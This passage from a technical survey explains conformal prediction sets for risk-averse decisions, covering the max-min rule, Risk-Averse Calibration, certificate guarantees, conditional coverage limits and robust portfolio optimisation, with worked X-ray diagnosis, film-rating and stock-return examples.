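This differs from maximising VaR for each patient, because the doctor can now choose which patients the permitted errors fall on. Suppose half of the patients have the mostly normal X-ray from the table, and the X-rays of the other half show COVID-19 beyond doubt. If the guarantee had to hold for each kind of patient, the best certificates at α = 0.05 would be 4 for the first half (with tests) and 10 for the second (with quarantine), an average of 7. If it only has to hold on average over all patients, the doctor can send the entire first half home with a certificate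 of 10. This certificate fails for 10% of them, or 5% of all patients, and the second half's certificates never fail. The average certificate rises to 10, but the guarantee no longer holds for the first half, who face twice the stated risk.

The problem also needs a cap on the certificates. Without one, the doctor could promise a utility of a million to one patient in twenty, break each promise, and still satisfy the constraint. Kiyani and colleagues therefore require ν(x) to be at most the highest utility in the table, which is 10 here.

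By the lemma, if C(X) contains the diagnosis for at least 95% of patients, then the max-min action's utility is at least as high as its worst utility over the set for at least 95% of patients.

### The worst case over populations

Suppose the doctor knows only the sets and their average coverage. Many populations of patients are consistent with this information, so Kiyani and colleagues judge a rule for turning sets into actions by the average certificate it can achieve in the least favourable of them. They prove that, for α below 0.5, the max-min rule is minimax optimal, meaning that no other rule does better by this criterion.

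The proof is easiest to follow when every patient receives the set {Normal, COVID-19}. If the doctor sends these patients home, they might all have COVID-19, and the utility would always be 0. If the doctor chooses quarantine or antibiotics, they might all be healthy, and the utility would always be 2. If the doctor orders tests, the lemma guarantees a certificate of 4 in every population where coverage holds. When patients can receive different sets, the population might still consist only of those with the least favourable set, and the same comparison applies.

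The condition that α is below 0.5 excludes only those guarantees that fail at least half the time. The proof doesn't use this condition, and Zheng and Jin state a more general version of the result for any α between 0 and 1.

The result is a fairly weak argument for the max-min rule, because other rules can tie with it. Suppose some patients receive {Normal} and others receive {Normal, COVID-19}. A doctor who ignores the sets and tests everyone has a worst case of 4. A doctor who follows the max-min rule has the same worst case, since the population might consist of healthy patients who all received the larger set. But the doctor who follows max-min can give anyone who receives {Normal} a certificate of 10, while the doctor who tests everyone can give only 4. The lemma is a better argument for the rule, because it shows that max-min yields the highest certificate each set supports.

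The max-min rule is also specific to quantiles. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, solve the corresponding problem for someone who wants the best average, assuming that the coverage holds for each kind of patient. Since up to α of the probability may lie outside the set, the lowest possible expected utility of an action is

(1 − α) × (its worst utility inside the set) + α × (its worst utility outside the set),

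provided that the outside value is the lower of the two. Otherwise it is just the worst utility inside.

With the set {Normal} and α = 0.10, No Action scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 by this formula, and Additional Testing scores 4. If sending a COVID-19 patient home had a utility of −100 instead of 0, the score of No Action would drop to −1, and a doctor who cares about the average would order tests. The max-min rule would still recommend No Action with a certificate of 10, because it depends only on outcomes in the set.

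### Choosing sets instead of policies

If the doctor always follows the max-min rule, the only thing left to choose is the set. Kiyani and colleagues therefore pose a second problem, in which the doctor chooses C(x) to

maximise E[max over a of min over y in C(X) of u(a, y)] subject to Pr[Y ∈ C(X)] ≥ 1 − α.

They prove that this problem has the same optimal value as the problem of choosing a policy and its certificates, and that an optimal solution of either can be turned into an optimal solution of the other.

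One direction is the lemma: given any sets with enough coverage, the max-min actions and their worst utilities form a policy with valid certificates, and the average certificate is exactly the value of the second problem. For the other direction, start with any policy a(x) and valid certificates ν(x), and define

C(x) = {y : u(a(x), y) ≥ ν(x)}.

This set contains exactly the outcomes for which the doctor keeps her promise. She keeps it with probability at least 1 − α, so the set contains the diagnosis with at least the required probability. The action a(x) yields utility of at least ν(x) for every outcome in the set, so the max-min action's worst-case utility over the set is also at least ν(x).

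In the patient population above, the construction gives {Normal} to the half with the mostly normal X-ray and {COVID-19} to the half with the clear one. The average coverage is (0.90 + 1)/2 = 0.95, and both certificates are 10.

If the doctor can't keep a promise under any diagnosis, the prediction set is empty. Kiyani and colleagues fix this by adding an outcome for which some action yields the highest utility in the table. In the X-ray example, any diagnosis will do, since each has an action that yields 10. Adding an outcome cannot reduce the coverage, and the resulting certificate of 10 is at least as high as the original promise because of the cap.

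Kiyani and colleagues call the theorem surprising because the max-min rule prepares for the worst distribution, which should make it too cautious, and because a set contains less information than a list of probabilities. Neither makes the decision worse, because the set is constructed from the best policy, which already takes all the probabilities and utilities into account. The max-min rule then only has to recover that policy's decision from the set.

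### A set for each purpose

The theorem therefore shows that some set that depends on the utilities and on α is good enough, but not that every set with 95% coverage is. For example, the set of all four diagnoses has 100% coverage for every patient, but applying the max-min rule to it always leads to ordering tests, with a certificate of 4 that the doctor could have promised without any model.

Kiyani and colleagues describe prediction sets as a "sufficient statistic" for this kind of decision. The usual meaning of the term is a summary of the data that loses nothing relevant to an unknown quantity, whatever the summary is later used for. A prediction set is sufficient only for the decision it was built for. Suppose that a hospital has to make two decisions about the first patient at α = 0.05:

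- An isolation bed is needed only for COVID-19. Reserving one has a utility of 5 whatever the diagnosis. Not reserving one has a utility of 10, or 0 if the patient has COVID-19.
- A course of antibiotics is needed only for pneumonia. Preparing one has a utility of 5 whatever the diagnosis. Not preparing one has a utility of 10, or 0 if the patient has pneumonia.

The best set for the bed decision is {Normal, Pneumonia, Lung Opacity}, which gives a certificate of 10 for not reserving one. For the antibiotics, {Normal, COVID-19} gives a certificate of 10 for not preparing them. Both sets have probability 0.95. A single set that gave 10 for both decisions would have to exclude both COVID-19 and pneumonia, and the remaining diagnoses have a probability of only 0.93. The list of four probabilities can be used for both decisions. Kiyani and colleagues mention that refined forms of decision calibration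 can serve many users with different utilities at once if they all maximise expected utility. They leave open whether anything similar is possible for users who maximise VaR.

The set also omits the relative likelihoods of its members, which an expected-utility maximiser needs. For example, the set {Normal, COVID-19} can have 95% coverage both for a patient who is probably healthy and for one who probably has COVID-19.

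Only half of the equivalence holds under a stricter guarantee. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani et al., 2026) requires the certificates to hold with probability 1 − α among the patients who receive each action. The best sets still lead to a valid policy, but there may be a better policy that no choice of sets leads to. This is because the sets determine who receives each action, so a change that improves coverage in one group of patients can also move patients between groups. In one of the paper's examples, a specialised treatment is excellent for a few easy cases and poor for everyone else. A doctor who chooses the policy directly can reserve the treatment for the easy cases. If the doctor uses sets instead, borderline cases may force the sets to grow until the max-min rule chooses a safe default.

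### When the action changes the outcome

All of these results assume that the outcome doesn't depend on the action. This holds when the outcome is a diagnosis, since what the doctor prescribes doesn't affect whether the patient has pneumonia at the time. It fails when the outcome is the patient's health a month later. Zheng and Jin study this second case, in which each action has its own possible outcome and needs its own prediction set.

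The certificates can fail more than 5% of the time even when each action's sets have 95% coverage. This is because the max-min rule favours actions whose sets look good, and a set can look good because it leaves out a bad outcome. Suppose there are two treatments, and each treatment's sets wrongly leave out a bad outcome for 5% of patients, a different 5% for each treatment. If these omissions make the treatment look like the better option, the rule will choose it for exactly the patients who will do badly on it. The certificates then fail for 10% of patients. With k treatments, the failure rate could reach k × 5%.

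Zheng and Jin instead require 95% coverage for the outcome of whichever action the max-min rule selects. Under this requirement they recover both the minimax result and the equivalence theorem. The requirement is circular, since the sets determine the action and the action determines which outcome the sets must cover. Their method avoids this by using one part of the data to fix the policy and another to calibrate the sets.

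### People who use prediction sets

The theorems describe a decision maker who follows the max-min rule exactly. Doctors may use a set differently, and Hullman and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to establish how much sets help them. Someone who wants the best average outcome has no single best way to use a set, and people in practice follow a variety of strategies. They may also read 95% coverage as the probability that a particular set contains the true outcome, although it is an average over many cases. Experiments have measured small benefits.

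How much a prediction set helps depends heavily on how the user chooses a label from it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extreme users who have to name the correct label. An expert always recognises the right answer if it is in the set, while a guesser picks a member at random. For the first X-ray patient, replacing {Normal} with {Normal, COVID-19} raises the expert's chance of a correct diagnosis from 90% to 95% but lowers the guesser's from 90% to 47.5%.

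Defenders of sets can reply that most of these objections concern people who want a good average or a correct label. Hullman and colleagues accept that the max-min rule gives a risk-averse user a clear way to act on a set, and report gains in accuracy when people must choose from within the set. A hospital could also let software apply the rule, so that the doctor sees a certificate for each action instead of a list of diagnoses. In the X-ray example, the screen would show 4 for Additional Testing, 2 for Antibiotics and Quarantine, and 0 for No Action. The doctor wouldn't have to judge how likely each diagnosis is, and could check the certificate for an alternative before overruling the recommendation. This is a good reason to use sets in the calculation, though they may still be a poor thing to show to people.

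One advantage of showing the set is that doctors can combine it with what they already know. If a reliable test has ruled out COVID-19, the doctor can remove it from {Normal, COVID-19} without losing any coverage, and the max-min rule then selects No Action with a certificate of 10. If she removes it on a hunch, coverage may fall below 95%, and the new certificate depends on the hunch being right.

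## Which prediction set gives the strongest guarantee?

Any set with enough coverage gives a valid certificate, but some give much higher certificates than others. Kiyani and colleagues look for the best sets in two stages. They first fix how much coverage one patient's set must have, and find the set with the highest certificate. They then divide the coverage among patients, since only the average has to reach 1 − α.

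### The best set for one patient

Let t be the coverage that a patient with X-ray x receives. The best certificate available at that coverage is

θ(x, t) = the largest ν such that some action a has Pr[u(a, Y) ≥ ν | X = x] ≥ t.

The action that attains it is a(x, t). At t = 1 − α, θ(x, t) is the highest VaR that any action offers this patient. The best set is then

C(x, t) = {y : u(a(x, t), y) ≥ θ(x, t)},

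which contains every diagnosis for which the chosen action does at least as well as the certificate. The argument that equated VaR with the best worst case also shows that no other set with coverage t supports a higher certificate.

Take the patient whose X-ray points to COVID-19, with probabilities of 0.90 for COVID-19, 0.05 for Normal, 0.03 for Lung Opacity and 0.02 for Pneumonia:

| Coverage t | Best certificate θ | Action | Best set |
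|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.90 | 10 | Quarantine | {COVID-19} |
| above 0.90, up to 0.93 | 8 | Additional Testing | {COVID-19, Lung Opacity} |
| above 0.93, up to 0.95 | 7 | Additional Testing | {COVID-19, Lung Opacity, Pneumonia} |
| above 0.95 | 4 | Additional Testing | all four diagnoses |

These sets can contain unnecessary diagnoses. For the patient with the mostly normal X-ray, the formula at t = 0.95 gives all four diagnoses, although {Normal, COVID-19} supports the same certificate of 4. The two extra diagnoses don't lower the certificate, because tests yield more than 4 for both. A set's size is therefore a poor measure of its usefulness to a VaR maximiser.

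### Dividing the coverage among patients

The second stage is to choose a coverage t(x) for each patient so as to

maximise E[θ(X, t(X))] subject to E[t(X)] ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are type A, who are healthy with probability 0.80 and have COVID-19 with probability 0.20. The other half are type B, who are certainly healthy. The hospital allows α = 0.10.

Sending a type A patient home yields 10 with probability 0.80, so the best certificate is 10 for any coverage up to 0.80. Above 0.80, the set must include both diagnoses, and the best certificate is 4, from ordering tests. For type B, the best certificate is 10 at any coverage. Covering each type at 0.90 would give certificates of 4 and 10, an average of 7. Covering type A at 0.80 and type B at 1.00 keeps the average coverage at 0.90, but both sets are then {Normal}, so every patient goes home with a certificate of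 10. As in the earlier example with two kinds of X-ray, all the permitted failures fall on one group, here type A, where one certificate in five is false.

This solution needs the upper quantile. With the lower quantile, which Kiyani and colleagues give in their footnote, the best certificate for type A at a coverage of exactly 0.80 would be 4. The later paper by Zhu and colleagues, which shares three authors with the earlier one, uses the upper quantile.

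A real hospital has far more than two types of patient, but Kiyani and colleagues prove that a single number β is enough to divide the coverage among them. One can think of β as a payment for coverage, measured in utility. Each patient gets the coverage

g(x, β) = the s between 0 and 1 that maximises θ(x, s) + βs.

Raising β increases coverage, and the right β makes the average coverage equal 1 − α. The same β applies to every patient because the hospital could otherwise gain utility by moving coverage from a patient for whom it lowers utility a lot to one for whom it lowers utility only a little.

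For type A, a coverage of 0.80 scores 10 + 0.80β, and full coverage scores 4 + β. Full coverage lowers utility by 6 points, so it scores higher only if β is above 30. Type B gets full coverage at any positive β, since this doesn't lower its utility. Any β between 0 and 30 therefore gives the average coverage of 0.90 that the hospital wants.

At α = 0.05 the hospital needs an average coverage of 0.95, but the average is 0.90 for β below 30 and 1.00 for β above 30. At exactly 30, type A's two options tie. The hospital can then reach 0.95 by giving half of the type A patients full coverage and the other half 0.80, for an average certificate of 8.5. If it tested all the type A patients, the average certificate would be 7. The theorem of Kiyani and colleagues avoids such cases by assuming that X varies continuously and that ties have probability zero. When ties do occur, Kiyani and colleagues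 add a little random noise to the probabilities, while Zheng and Jin randomise the policy itself, so in both approaches chance decides which of two identical patients gets tested.

Thresholding an ordinary conformal score cannot always produce the optimal sets. Raising the threshold only adds outcomes, so each larger set contains the smaller ones, but Kiyani and colleagues point out that the optimal sets need not be nested. Suppose a patient is healthy (Normal) with probability 0.30, has pneumonia or COVID-19 with probability 0.25 each, and has Lung Opacity with probability 0.20. For β below 7.5, the best set is {Normal}, with a certificate of 10. For β between 7.5 and 10, it is {Pneumonia, COVID-19, Lung Opacity}, which shares no outcome with the first set and has a certificate of 7. The optimum can also concentrate failures heavily on some patients. At a low β, the doctor sends this patient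 home with a certificate that has a 70% chance of being false.

### Risk-Averse Calibration

These formulas use the true probabilities. Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), the algorithm that Kiyani and colleagues build on them, uses a model's estimates instead. It computes θ, a and g as if the model were correct, which gives every patient a candidate set for each value of β. It then uses calibration data to choose β:

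1. Take as inputs the risk level α, n calibration cases with known diagnoses, and the new patient's X-ray.
2. For each possible diagnosis y, suppose that y is the new patient's true diagnosis. Find the smallest β for which the candidate sets contain the diagnosis in at least a fraction 1 − α of all n + 1 cases. Call it β_y.
3. Put y into the final set if the new patient's candidate set at β_y contains it.

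The doctor then applies the max-min rule to the final set, and the worst utility of the chosen action is the certificate.

Suppose the hospital has 19 calibration cases, 9 of type A and 10 of type B, with α = 0.10 and a model that gives the correct probabilities. The candidate sets must then contain the diagnosis in at least 18 of 20 cases. The new patient is type A, so only Normal and COVID-19 are possible.

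If one of the nine type A cases had COVID-19, then at a low β every candidate set is {Normal}, and these sets cover 18 of the calibration cases. That coverage is enough whichever diagnosis the new patient has, so β stays low for both diagnoses. The new patient's candidate set contains Normal but not COVID-19, so the final set is {Normal}, and the patient goes home with a certificate of 10.

If two of the nine had COVID-19, a low β covers only 17 calibration cases. If we suppose the new patient is healthy, the count rises to 18, so Normal enters the final set as before. If we suppose the patient has COVID-19, the count stays at 17, so β has to rise to 30, which adds COVID-19 to the candidate sets for type A. COVID-19 then enters the final set too, and the doctor orders tests with a certificate of 4. One more sick patient in the records changes the decision because there is so little calibration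 data.

The proof of coverage uses only the round of the second step in which y is the true diagnosis. In that round, all n + 1 cases are paired with their true diagnoses, and β does not depend on the order of the cases. At least a fraction 1 − α of the cases have sets that contain their diagnosis. If the cases are exchangeable, the new patient is as likely as any other to be among them, so the final set contains the true diagnosis with probability at least 1 − α. This makes the max-min certificate valid for any model and any utility table.

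The quality of the model determines how high the certificates are. If its probabilities are close to the truth, the candidate sets are close to the optimal ones. Suppose instead that the model assigns everyone the overall rates, 90% healthy and 10% COVID-19. At α = 0.10, the hospital loses nothing, because these rates justify sending everyone home with a certificate of 10. At α = 0.05, the hospital tests everyone with a certificate of 4, whereas a model that distinguishes the two types gives an average certificate of 7 without random tie-breaking.

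RAC tries every outcome and compares every action, so it suits problems with few outcomes and actions. Zheng and Jin avoid trying every outcome by counting the new case as a miss in advance, which makes the method slightly more cautious but lets them use one β for all outcomes. Wang and Dobriban adapted RAC to sets designed for expected loss.

### Tests on X-rays and films

Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on a public collection of chest X-rays with the four diagnoses and the utility table used here. They fine-tuned Inception-v3, an image-recognition network, on 70% of the images, calibrated on 10% and tested on 20%. They compared RAC with four other methods. Three of them apply the max-min rule to split conformal sets, using different scores:

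- one minus the model's probability for the diagnosis;
- the total probability of the diagnoses that the model considers more likely;
- a greedy score that Cortes-Gomez and colleagues designed in 2024 with the decision in mind.

The fourth applies a strengthened form of decision calibration to the model's forecasts and then best-responds to them.

RAC gave the highest average certificate of the set-based methods at every α tested, and also the highest average utility. All the set-based methods reached their target coverage. Best response had a higher average utility than any of them, but it took no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. RAC at α = 0.02 did so in under 10% of them, and its average utility was less than 5% below that of best response.

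This contrast arises partly because best response is not designed to avoid rare disasters, but the forecasts must also contribute. With this utility table, No Action has the highest expected utility only if the forecast probability of Normal is at least 7/13, or about 54%. The recalibrated forecasts therefore gave most of the COVID-19 patients at least that probability of being healthy. With a sharper model, best response would make fewer of these errors, leaving fewer for RAC to correct.

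Zhu and colleagues repeated the X-ray test with 40 random seeds at α = 0.05, while developing a method that gives a separate guarantee for each action. RAC's sets contained 3.25 of the four diagnoses on average, so at least a quarter of the patients must have received all four. Their certificate was therefore 4, which can be guaranteed without a model. RAC, best response and the methods using the two standard conformal scores never chose Quarantine. RAC therefore kept its rate of critical errors low by ordering tests or, less plausibly, antibiotics for COVID-19 patients instead of sending them home.

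The second experiment used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from 1 to 5. The utility of recommending a film is its rating minus 3, and the utility of not recommending it is 0. Kiyani and colleagues trained a neural network on 80% of the data and used 10% each for calibration and testing. A critical error was recommending a film that the user rated 1 or 2. RAC at α = 0.05 made 75% fewer critical errors than best response, but its average utility was 15% lower. Both figures matter because a system that never recommended anything would make no critical errors but have an average utility of 0.

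In both experiments the outcome doesn't depend on the action. Zheng and Jin tried RAC on problems where the outcome does depend on it. In a simulation with three actions and four outcomes, RAC's coverage fell slightly below the target. On data from an email campaign with 64,000 customers, its coverage stayed above the target, but RAC's average certificate was lower than that of their own method, which builds a separate set for each action.

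### When the outcome can fall outside the set

RAC controls how often the set contains the outcome. The utility can reach the certificate more often than that, because an outcome outside the set may still yield enough utility. The difference is small for RAC's candidate sets, since they include every outcome for which the chosen action does well enough. It can be large when the outcomes are continuous and the sets have a fixed simple shape, such as a circle or a box.

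*Conformal Robustness Control* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, ICLR 2026) illustrates this with an investor who divides money between two assets. The prediction set is a circle of possible pairs of returns, and the investor chooses the portfolio with the best worst case over the circle. For a given portfolio, the worst case is a single point on the circle's edge. A straight line through this point separates the pairs that are worse for the investor than the worst case in the circle from those that are better. Most of the area outside the circle lies on the better side, so the certificate can hold even when the actual returns fall outside the circle.

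Hu and colleagues use losses, so a lower certificate is better. A circle with 90% coverage gives a certificate of 1.93, which holds 98% of the time. A smaller circle contains the outcome only 56% of the time, but its certificate of 1.25 still holds the required 90% of the time. The smaller circle also reduces the average loss from 0.32 to 0.17.

These rates follow from the normal distribution. Suppose that returns are normal, and that the set is an ellipsoid reaching r standard deviations from the mean in every direction. For any portfolio, the worst return over the set is its mean return minus r of its own standard deviations. The return is at least this high with probability Φ(r), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This probability does not depend on the number of assets, but coverage does, because with more assets there are more directions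 in which the outcome can leave the set:

| Assets | Target | r | Coverage | Probability that the certificate holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% coverage | 2.15 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 2 | certificate holds 90% of the time | 1.28 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 15 | 90% coverage | 4.72 | 0.90 | 0.999999 |
| 15 | certificate holds 90% of the time | 1.28 | below 0.00001 | 0.90 |

With 15 assets, if an investor requires the prediction set to have 90% coverage, the resulting certificate fails about once in a million cases, even though one failure in ten was acceptable. The set whose certificate fails one time in ten almost never contains the actual returns, so it is useful only for choosing the portfolio, not as a prediction.

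### Uncertainty sets before conformal prediction

Researchers in robust optimisation, which means choosing decisions by their worst case over a set, used such sets to approximate VaR long before they adopted conformal prediction. Hu and colleagues trace this early work to papers by El Ghaoui and colleagues (2003), Natarajan and colleagues (2008) and Bertsimas and colleagues (2018).

El Ghaoui, Oks and Oustry considered an investor who knows only the mean and covariance of the returns. Whatever the distribution, a portfolio's return falls r or more standard deviations below its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + r²). At r = 3 this is 0.10, so the worst case over an ellipsoid with r = 3 is a lower bound on VaR at α = 0.10. This worst case is much easier to maximise than VaR itself. The bound holds for any number of assets, even though with 15 normally distributed assets the ellipsoid would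 contain the returns only about 12% of the time.

Conformal prediction entered the field around 2021 and introduced the coverage requirement. This approach gives a guarantee from data without assumptions about the mean, the covariance or the shape of the distribution. But it is more cautious than necessary, as the table shows, a problem that a standard textbook on robust optimisation had already warned about in 2009.

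### Calibrating the decision directly

One of the two ways to remove this caution is to give the set a better shape. For a fixed portfolio, the ideal set is everything on the better side of the straight line, which makes coverage equal to the probability that the certificate holds. Hu and colleagues prove that if sets can take any shape, the best average certificate is the same whether coverage is required or only the certificate has to hold. This agrees with the equivalence that Kiyani and colleagues proved. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) learns sets with flat sides that cut off the directions of high loss. In its illustration, such a set has the same 85% coverage as standard ones but a lower worst-case loss.

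The other way is to keep the set's shape simple and drop the coverage requirement. Hu and colleagues train a model to output a box or an ellipsoid for each case, minimising the average certificate subject to the certificate holding in at least a fraction 1 − α of the training cases. Whether a certificate holds is a yes-or-no outcome with no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth approximation to train by gradient descent.

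They tested this on daily returns of US stocks from 2012 to 2020, drawing 15 stocks at random from 64 in each run. One baseline is a standard conformal set. The other trains the model to lower the certificate but still requires coverage. The results at α = 0.10, in per cent per day, were:

| Shape | Method | Loss certificate | How often it held | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Standard conformal | 3.79 | 99.9% | −0.051 |
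| Box | Trained, with coverage | 2.13 | 96.7% | −0.046 |
| Box | Direct | 1.16 | 90.9% | −0.055 |
| Ellipsoid | Standard conformal | 6.35 | 99.9% | −0.069 |
| Ellipsoid | Trained, with coverage | 5.00 | 98.6% | −0.071 |
| Ellipsoid | Direct | 1.03 | 90.8% | −0.077 |

With ellipsoids, the direct method cut the certified loss to about a sixth of the standard conformal figure, while the average daily gain rose only from 0.069% to 0.077%. The method therefore improved the guarantee much more than the return, but a lower certified loss is still valuable to someone who must hold reserves against it.

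Hu and colleagues also compared their method with RAC on a small problem with two assets, dividing the possible portfolios and returns into a grid so that RAC could handle them. RAC's loss certificate was 1.73 with the coarsest grid and 1.58 with the finest, compared with 1.38 for their method. For these returns, 1.38 is about the lowest 90% loss limit that any single portfolio can have. Since the two approaches are equivalent when prediction sets can take any shape, the grid probably explains most of RAC's disadvantage. RAC can still be hard to use for continuous decisions, because the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of assets.

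The direct method has a weaker guarantee than conformal prediction because its certificates may hold in slightly less than a fraction 1 − α of cases. The shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. To get an exact guarantee, Hu and colleagues add a calibration step much like RAC's. They set aside part of the data, try each possible outcome for the new case, and enlarge the set until the certificate holds in a fraction 1 − α of the cases. The outcomes that pass form a new set, and the investor chooses the decision with the best worst case over that set. The proof again relies on coverage, but the shape of the covered set now comes from the decision.

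In one simulation with α = 0.10, this exact guarantee cost most of the gain:

| Method | Loss certificate | How often it held | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, without calibration | 8.66 | 89.5% | 59.8% |
| Direct, with calibration | 9.41 | 90.9% | 90.5% |
| Calibration only | 9.58 | 93.5% | 93.2% |

The last two certificates differ by less than they vary between runs, which was about 0.5. An investor who can accept 89.5% instead of 90% may prefer to skip the calibration, but then has no exact guarantee for a new case.

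### Choosing the level of caution

All of these methods take α as given, although users may not know how much performance they give up for a stricter guarantee. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) bounds this loss using the size of the calibrated forecast errors and the sensitivity of the decision problem to them, so the loss can differ greatly between two users with the same coverage. Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, estimate both the miscoverage and the regret (the loss compared with the best decision in hindsight) at each level of caution, with finite-sample guarantees on both. A hospital or an investor could then see the whole trade-off before choosing a level.

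## For which cases does the guarantee hold?

A hospital that allows 5% of its certificates to be false may still care which patients receive the false ones. The guarantees so far hold on average over patients, and in the two-type hospital every false certificate went to the same type. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a more extreme case. A doctor tells each patient how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, and 95% of these statements are correct. The statements could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if those patients make up at most 5% of the total.

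The average does put a limit on this. If a share δ of patients each have a failure rate above α/δ, then their failures alone exceed α. All but a share δ of patients must therefore have coverage of at least

1 − α/δ.

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) derives this from Markov's inequality. At α = 0.05, at least half of the patients have coverage of 90% or more, and at least nine in ten have coverage of 50% or more. There is no guarantee for the 5% of patients with the lowest coverage. The two-type hospital reaches the limit exactly, since at α = 0.10 half of its patients have coverage of 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80.

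Real predictors usually spread their errors more evenly. Colombo's second bound uses the variance V of coverage across cases, and replaces α/δ with α + √(V(1 − δ)/δ). On four public datasets, the estimated variance was between 0.007 and 0.015. With V = 0.01, at least nine cases in ten have coverage of 65% or more. Part of the estimated variance is probably noise, because each local coverage estimate uses only a few neighbouring cases, so the true coverage may be more even.

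### Why no method can protect every patient

Ideally, each patient's set would contain the correct diagnosis with probability 0.95 given that patient's own X-ray. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, adapts a lemma by Lei and Wasserman to show that a method can guarantee this only if its sets are too large to be useful. Suppose a method achieves coverage of 1 − α for almost every observation x, whatever the distribution of the data. Then, at almost every x that has probability zero on its own, the set includes each possible label with probability at least 1 − α. With four diagnoses and α = 0.05, the set at such an x contains at least 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 diagnoses on average. When the outcome is a number, the set is infinitely long with probability at least 0.95.

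The proof compares two hospitals that are very likely to produce the same data. The first is any hospital with 10,000 labelled X-rays. We pick out a class of X-rays so rare that only one patient in a million has one. The second hospital is identical, except that every patient in this class has COVID-19. With probability of about 99%, the data contain no X-ray from the class, so they look the same in both hospitals. In the second hospital, the method must include COVID-19 in these patients' sets with probability at least 0.95. In the first, it must therefore do so with probability at least 0.94, whatever these patients really have. Choosing a rarer class brings this figure as close to 0.95 as we like. The same argument works for the other three diagnoses, and for X-rays of any kind.

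It also applies directly to certificates. If a certificate has to hold for every kind of patient, it must be true under each of the four diagnoses with probability at least 0.95, and so under all four at once with probability at least 0.80. No action in the utility table yields a utility above 4 under all four diagnoses. The doctor can therefore promise a utility above 4 at most 20% of the time, however good the model is.

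One way around this problem is to observe less about each patient. If the doctor knew only the patient's sex, about half of the calibration cases would match each new patient exactly, and the hospital could calibrate on those alone. The other way is to make assumptions, for example that similar X-rays always come with similar probabilities. Under that assumption, the second hospital cannot exist, and methods that use nearby cases can approach 95% coverage for each patient as the data grow. But the data cannot confirm such an assumption for X-rays that they do not contain.

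Ignoring rare groups does not help much either. Barber and colleagues consider the weaker demand that coverage hold in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to meet it is to require marginal coverage of 1 − αδ, which is 99.5% when α = 0.05 and δ = 0.10. Even if all the failures fell on a single tenth of the patients, only 5% of that tenth would be affected. For numerical outcomes, they prove that no method can produce much shorter sets than this one, apart from a small saving from occasionally returning an empty set. The demand is hard to meet because "every group" includes groups that nobody would think of.

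### Groups chosen in advance

A hospital can do much better if it names the groups it cares about before calibrating. If the groups do not overlap, it can run conformal prediction separately in each one. Vovk proves that this gives the chosen coverage within every group, even when the groups depend on the label. In a spam-filtering test with a permitted error of 5%, ordinary calibration had error rates of 3.6% for legitimate email and 9.1% for spam, averaged over eight runs. Calibrating the two classes separately brought both rates to about 5.1%.

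Calibrating by diagnosis would change the two-type hospital's policy. All of its COVID-19 patients are type A and look just like the healthy patients of that type. To cover 90% of the COVID-19 patients, the hospital would have to include COVID-19 in the sets of at least 90% of type A patients, and under the max-min rule it would not send any of those patients home.

The price is data. At α = 0.05, a group with fewer than 19 calibration cases gets sets that contain every diagnosis, and Vovk suggests keeping at least about 100 cases in a typical group. Overlapping groups are harder, because a 70-year-old woman who smokes belongs to at least three. Barber and colleagues give her the highest threshold of any group she belongs to, which is safe but can produce very large sets. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, instead give each group a number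 and use the sum of her groups' numbers as her threshold. They choose the numbers jointly so that every group has the right coverage. Within each group G, coverage is then at least 1 − α and at most

1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × Pr[X ∈ G]).

With five groups and 1,999 calibration cases, the excess for a group that contains a tenth of the patients is at most 2.5 percentage points. The method requires a new regression for every patient. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) requires only one for all patients and allows partial group membership.

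The number of groups matters less than how finely they can divide the data. Suppose the hospital wants coverage within every large enough neighbourhood of similar X-rays, where similarity is measured by the pixel-by-pixel distance between images. Barber and colleagues show that if an image has more than about twice as many pixels as there are X-rays in the data, no method can improve much on the crude one. A 300 by 300 image has 90,000 pixels, so the hospital would need at least 45,000 X-rays for this result not to apply, about twice as many as there are in the collection used in the X-ray experiments.

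### A guarantee for each action

Groups based on age or diagnosis do not answer one question that a doctor is likely to ask. Before sending a patient home, the doctor wants to know how often that decision turns out badly, and a good record with quarantined patients is no comfort. Zhu and colleagues therefore require the certificates to hold among the patients who receive each action:

Pr[u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X) | a(X) = a] ≥ 1 − α for every action a.

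In the earlier hospital example, half of the patients have the mostly normal X-ray and half clearly have COVID-19. At α = 0.05, the hospital could send the first half home with a certificate of 10, because 95% of all certificates held. The new constraint forbids this, since only 90% of the certificates hold among patients sent home. But failures can still be concentrated in one kind of patient among those who receive the same action. For example, the constraint allows the two-type hospital's policy at α = 0.10, where both types go home and 90% of their certificates hold, although one in five fails for type A.

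Methods for groups chosen in advance do not apply here, because each patient's group depends on the patient's set. Suppose too many certificates fail among the patients sent home. The hospital can enlarge these patients' sets, but as soon as a set contains an illness as well as Normal, the max-min rule calls for tests. The patient then moves from the group the hospital was trying to fix to another group, whose coverage also changes.

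Because of this circularity, some valid policies don't come from any sets, even though valid sets always give a valid policy. Suppose every patient has the mostly normal X-ray and α = 0.05. A doctor who chooses the policy directly can send everyone home, promise a utility of 10 to a random half, and promise 0 to the rest. The promise of 10 fails 10% of the time and the promise of 0 never fails, so 95% of the promises hold, and the average promised utility is 5.

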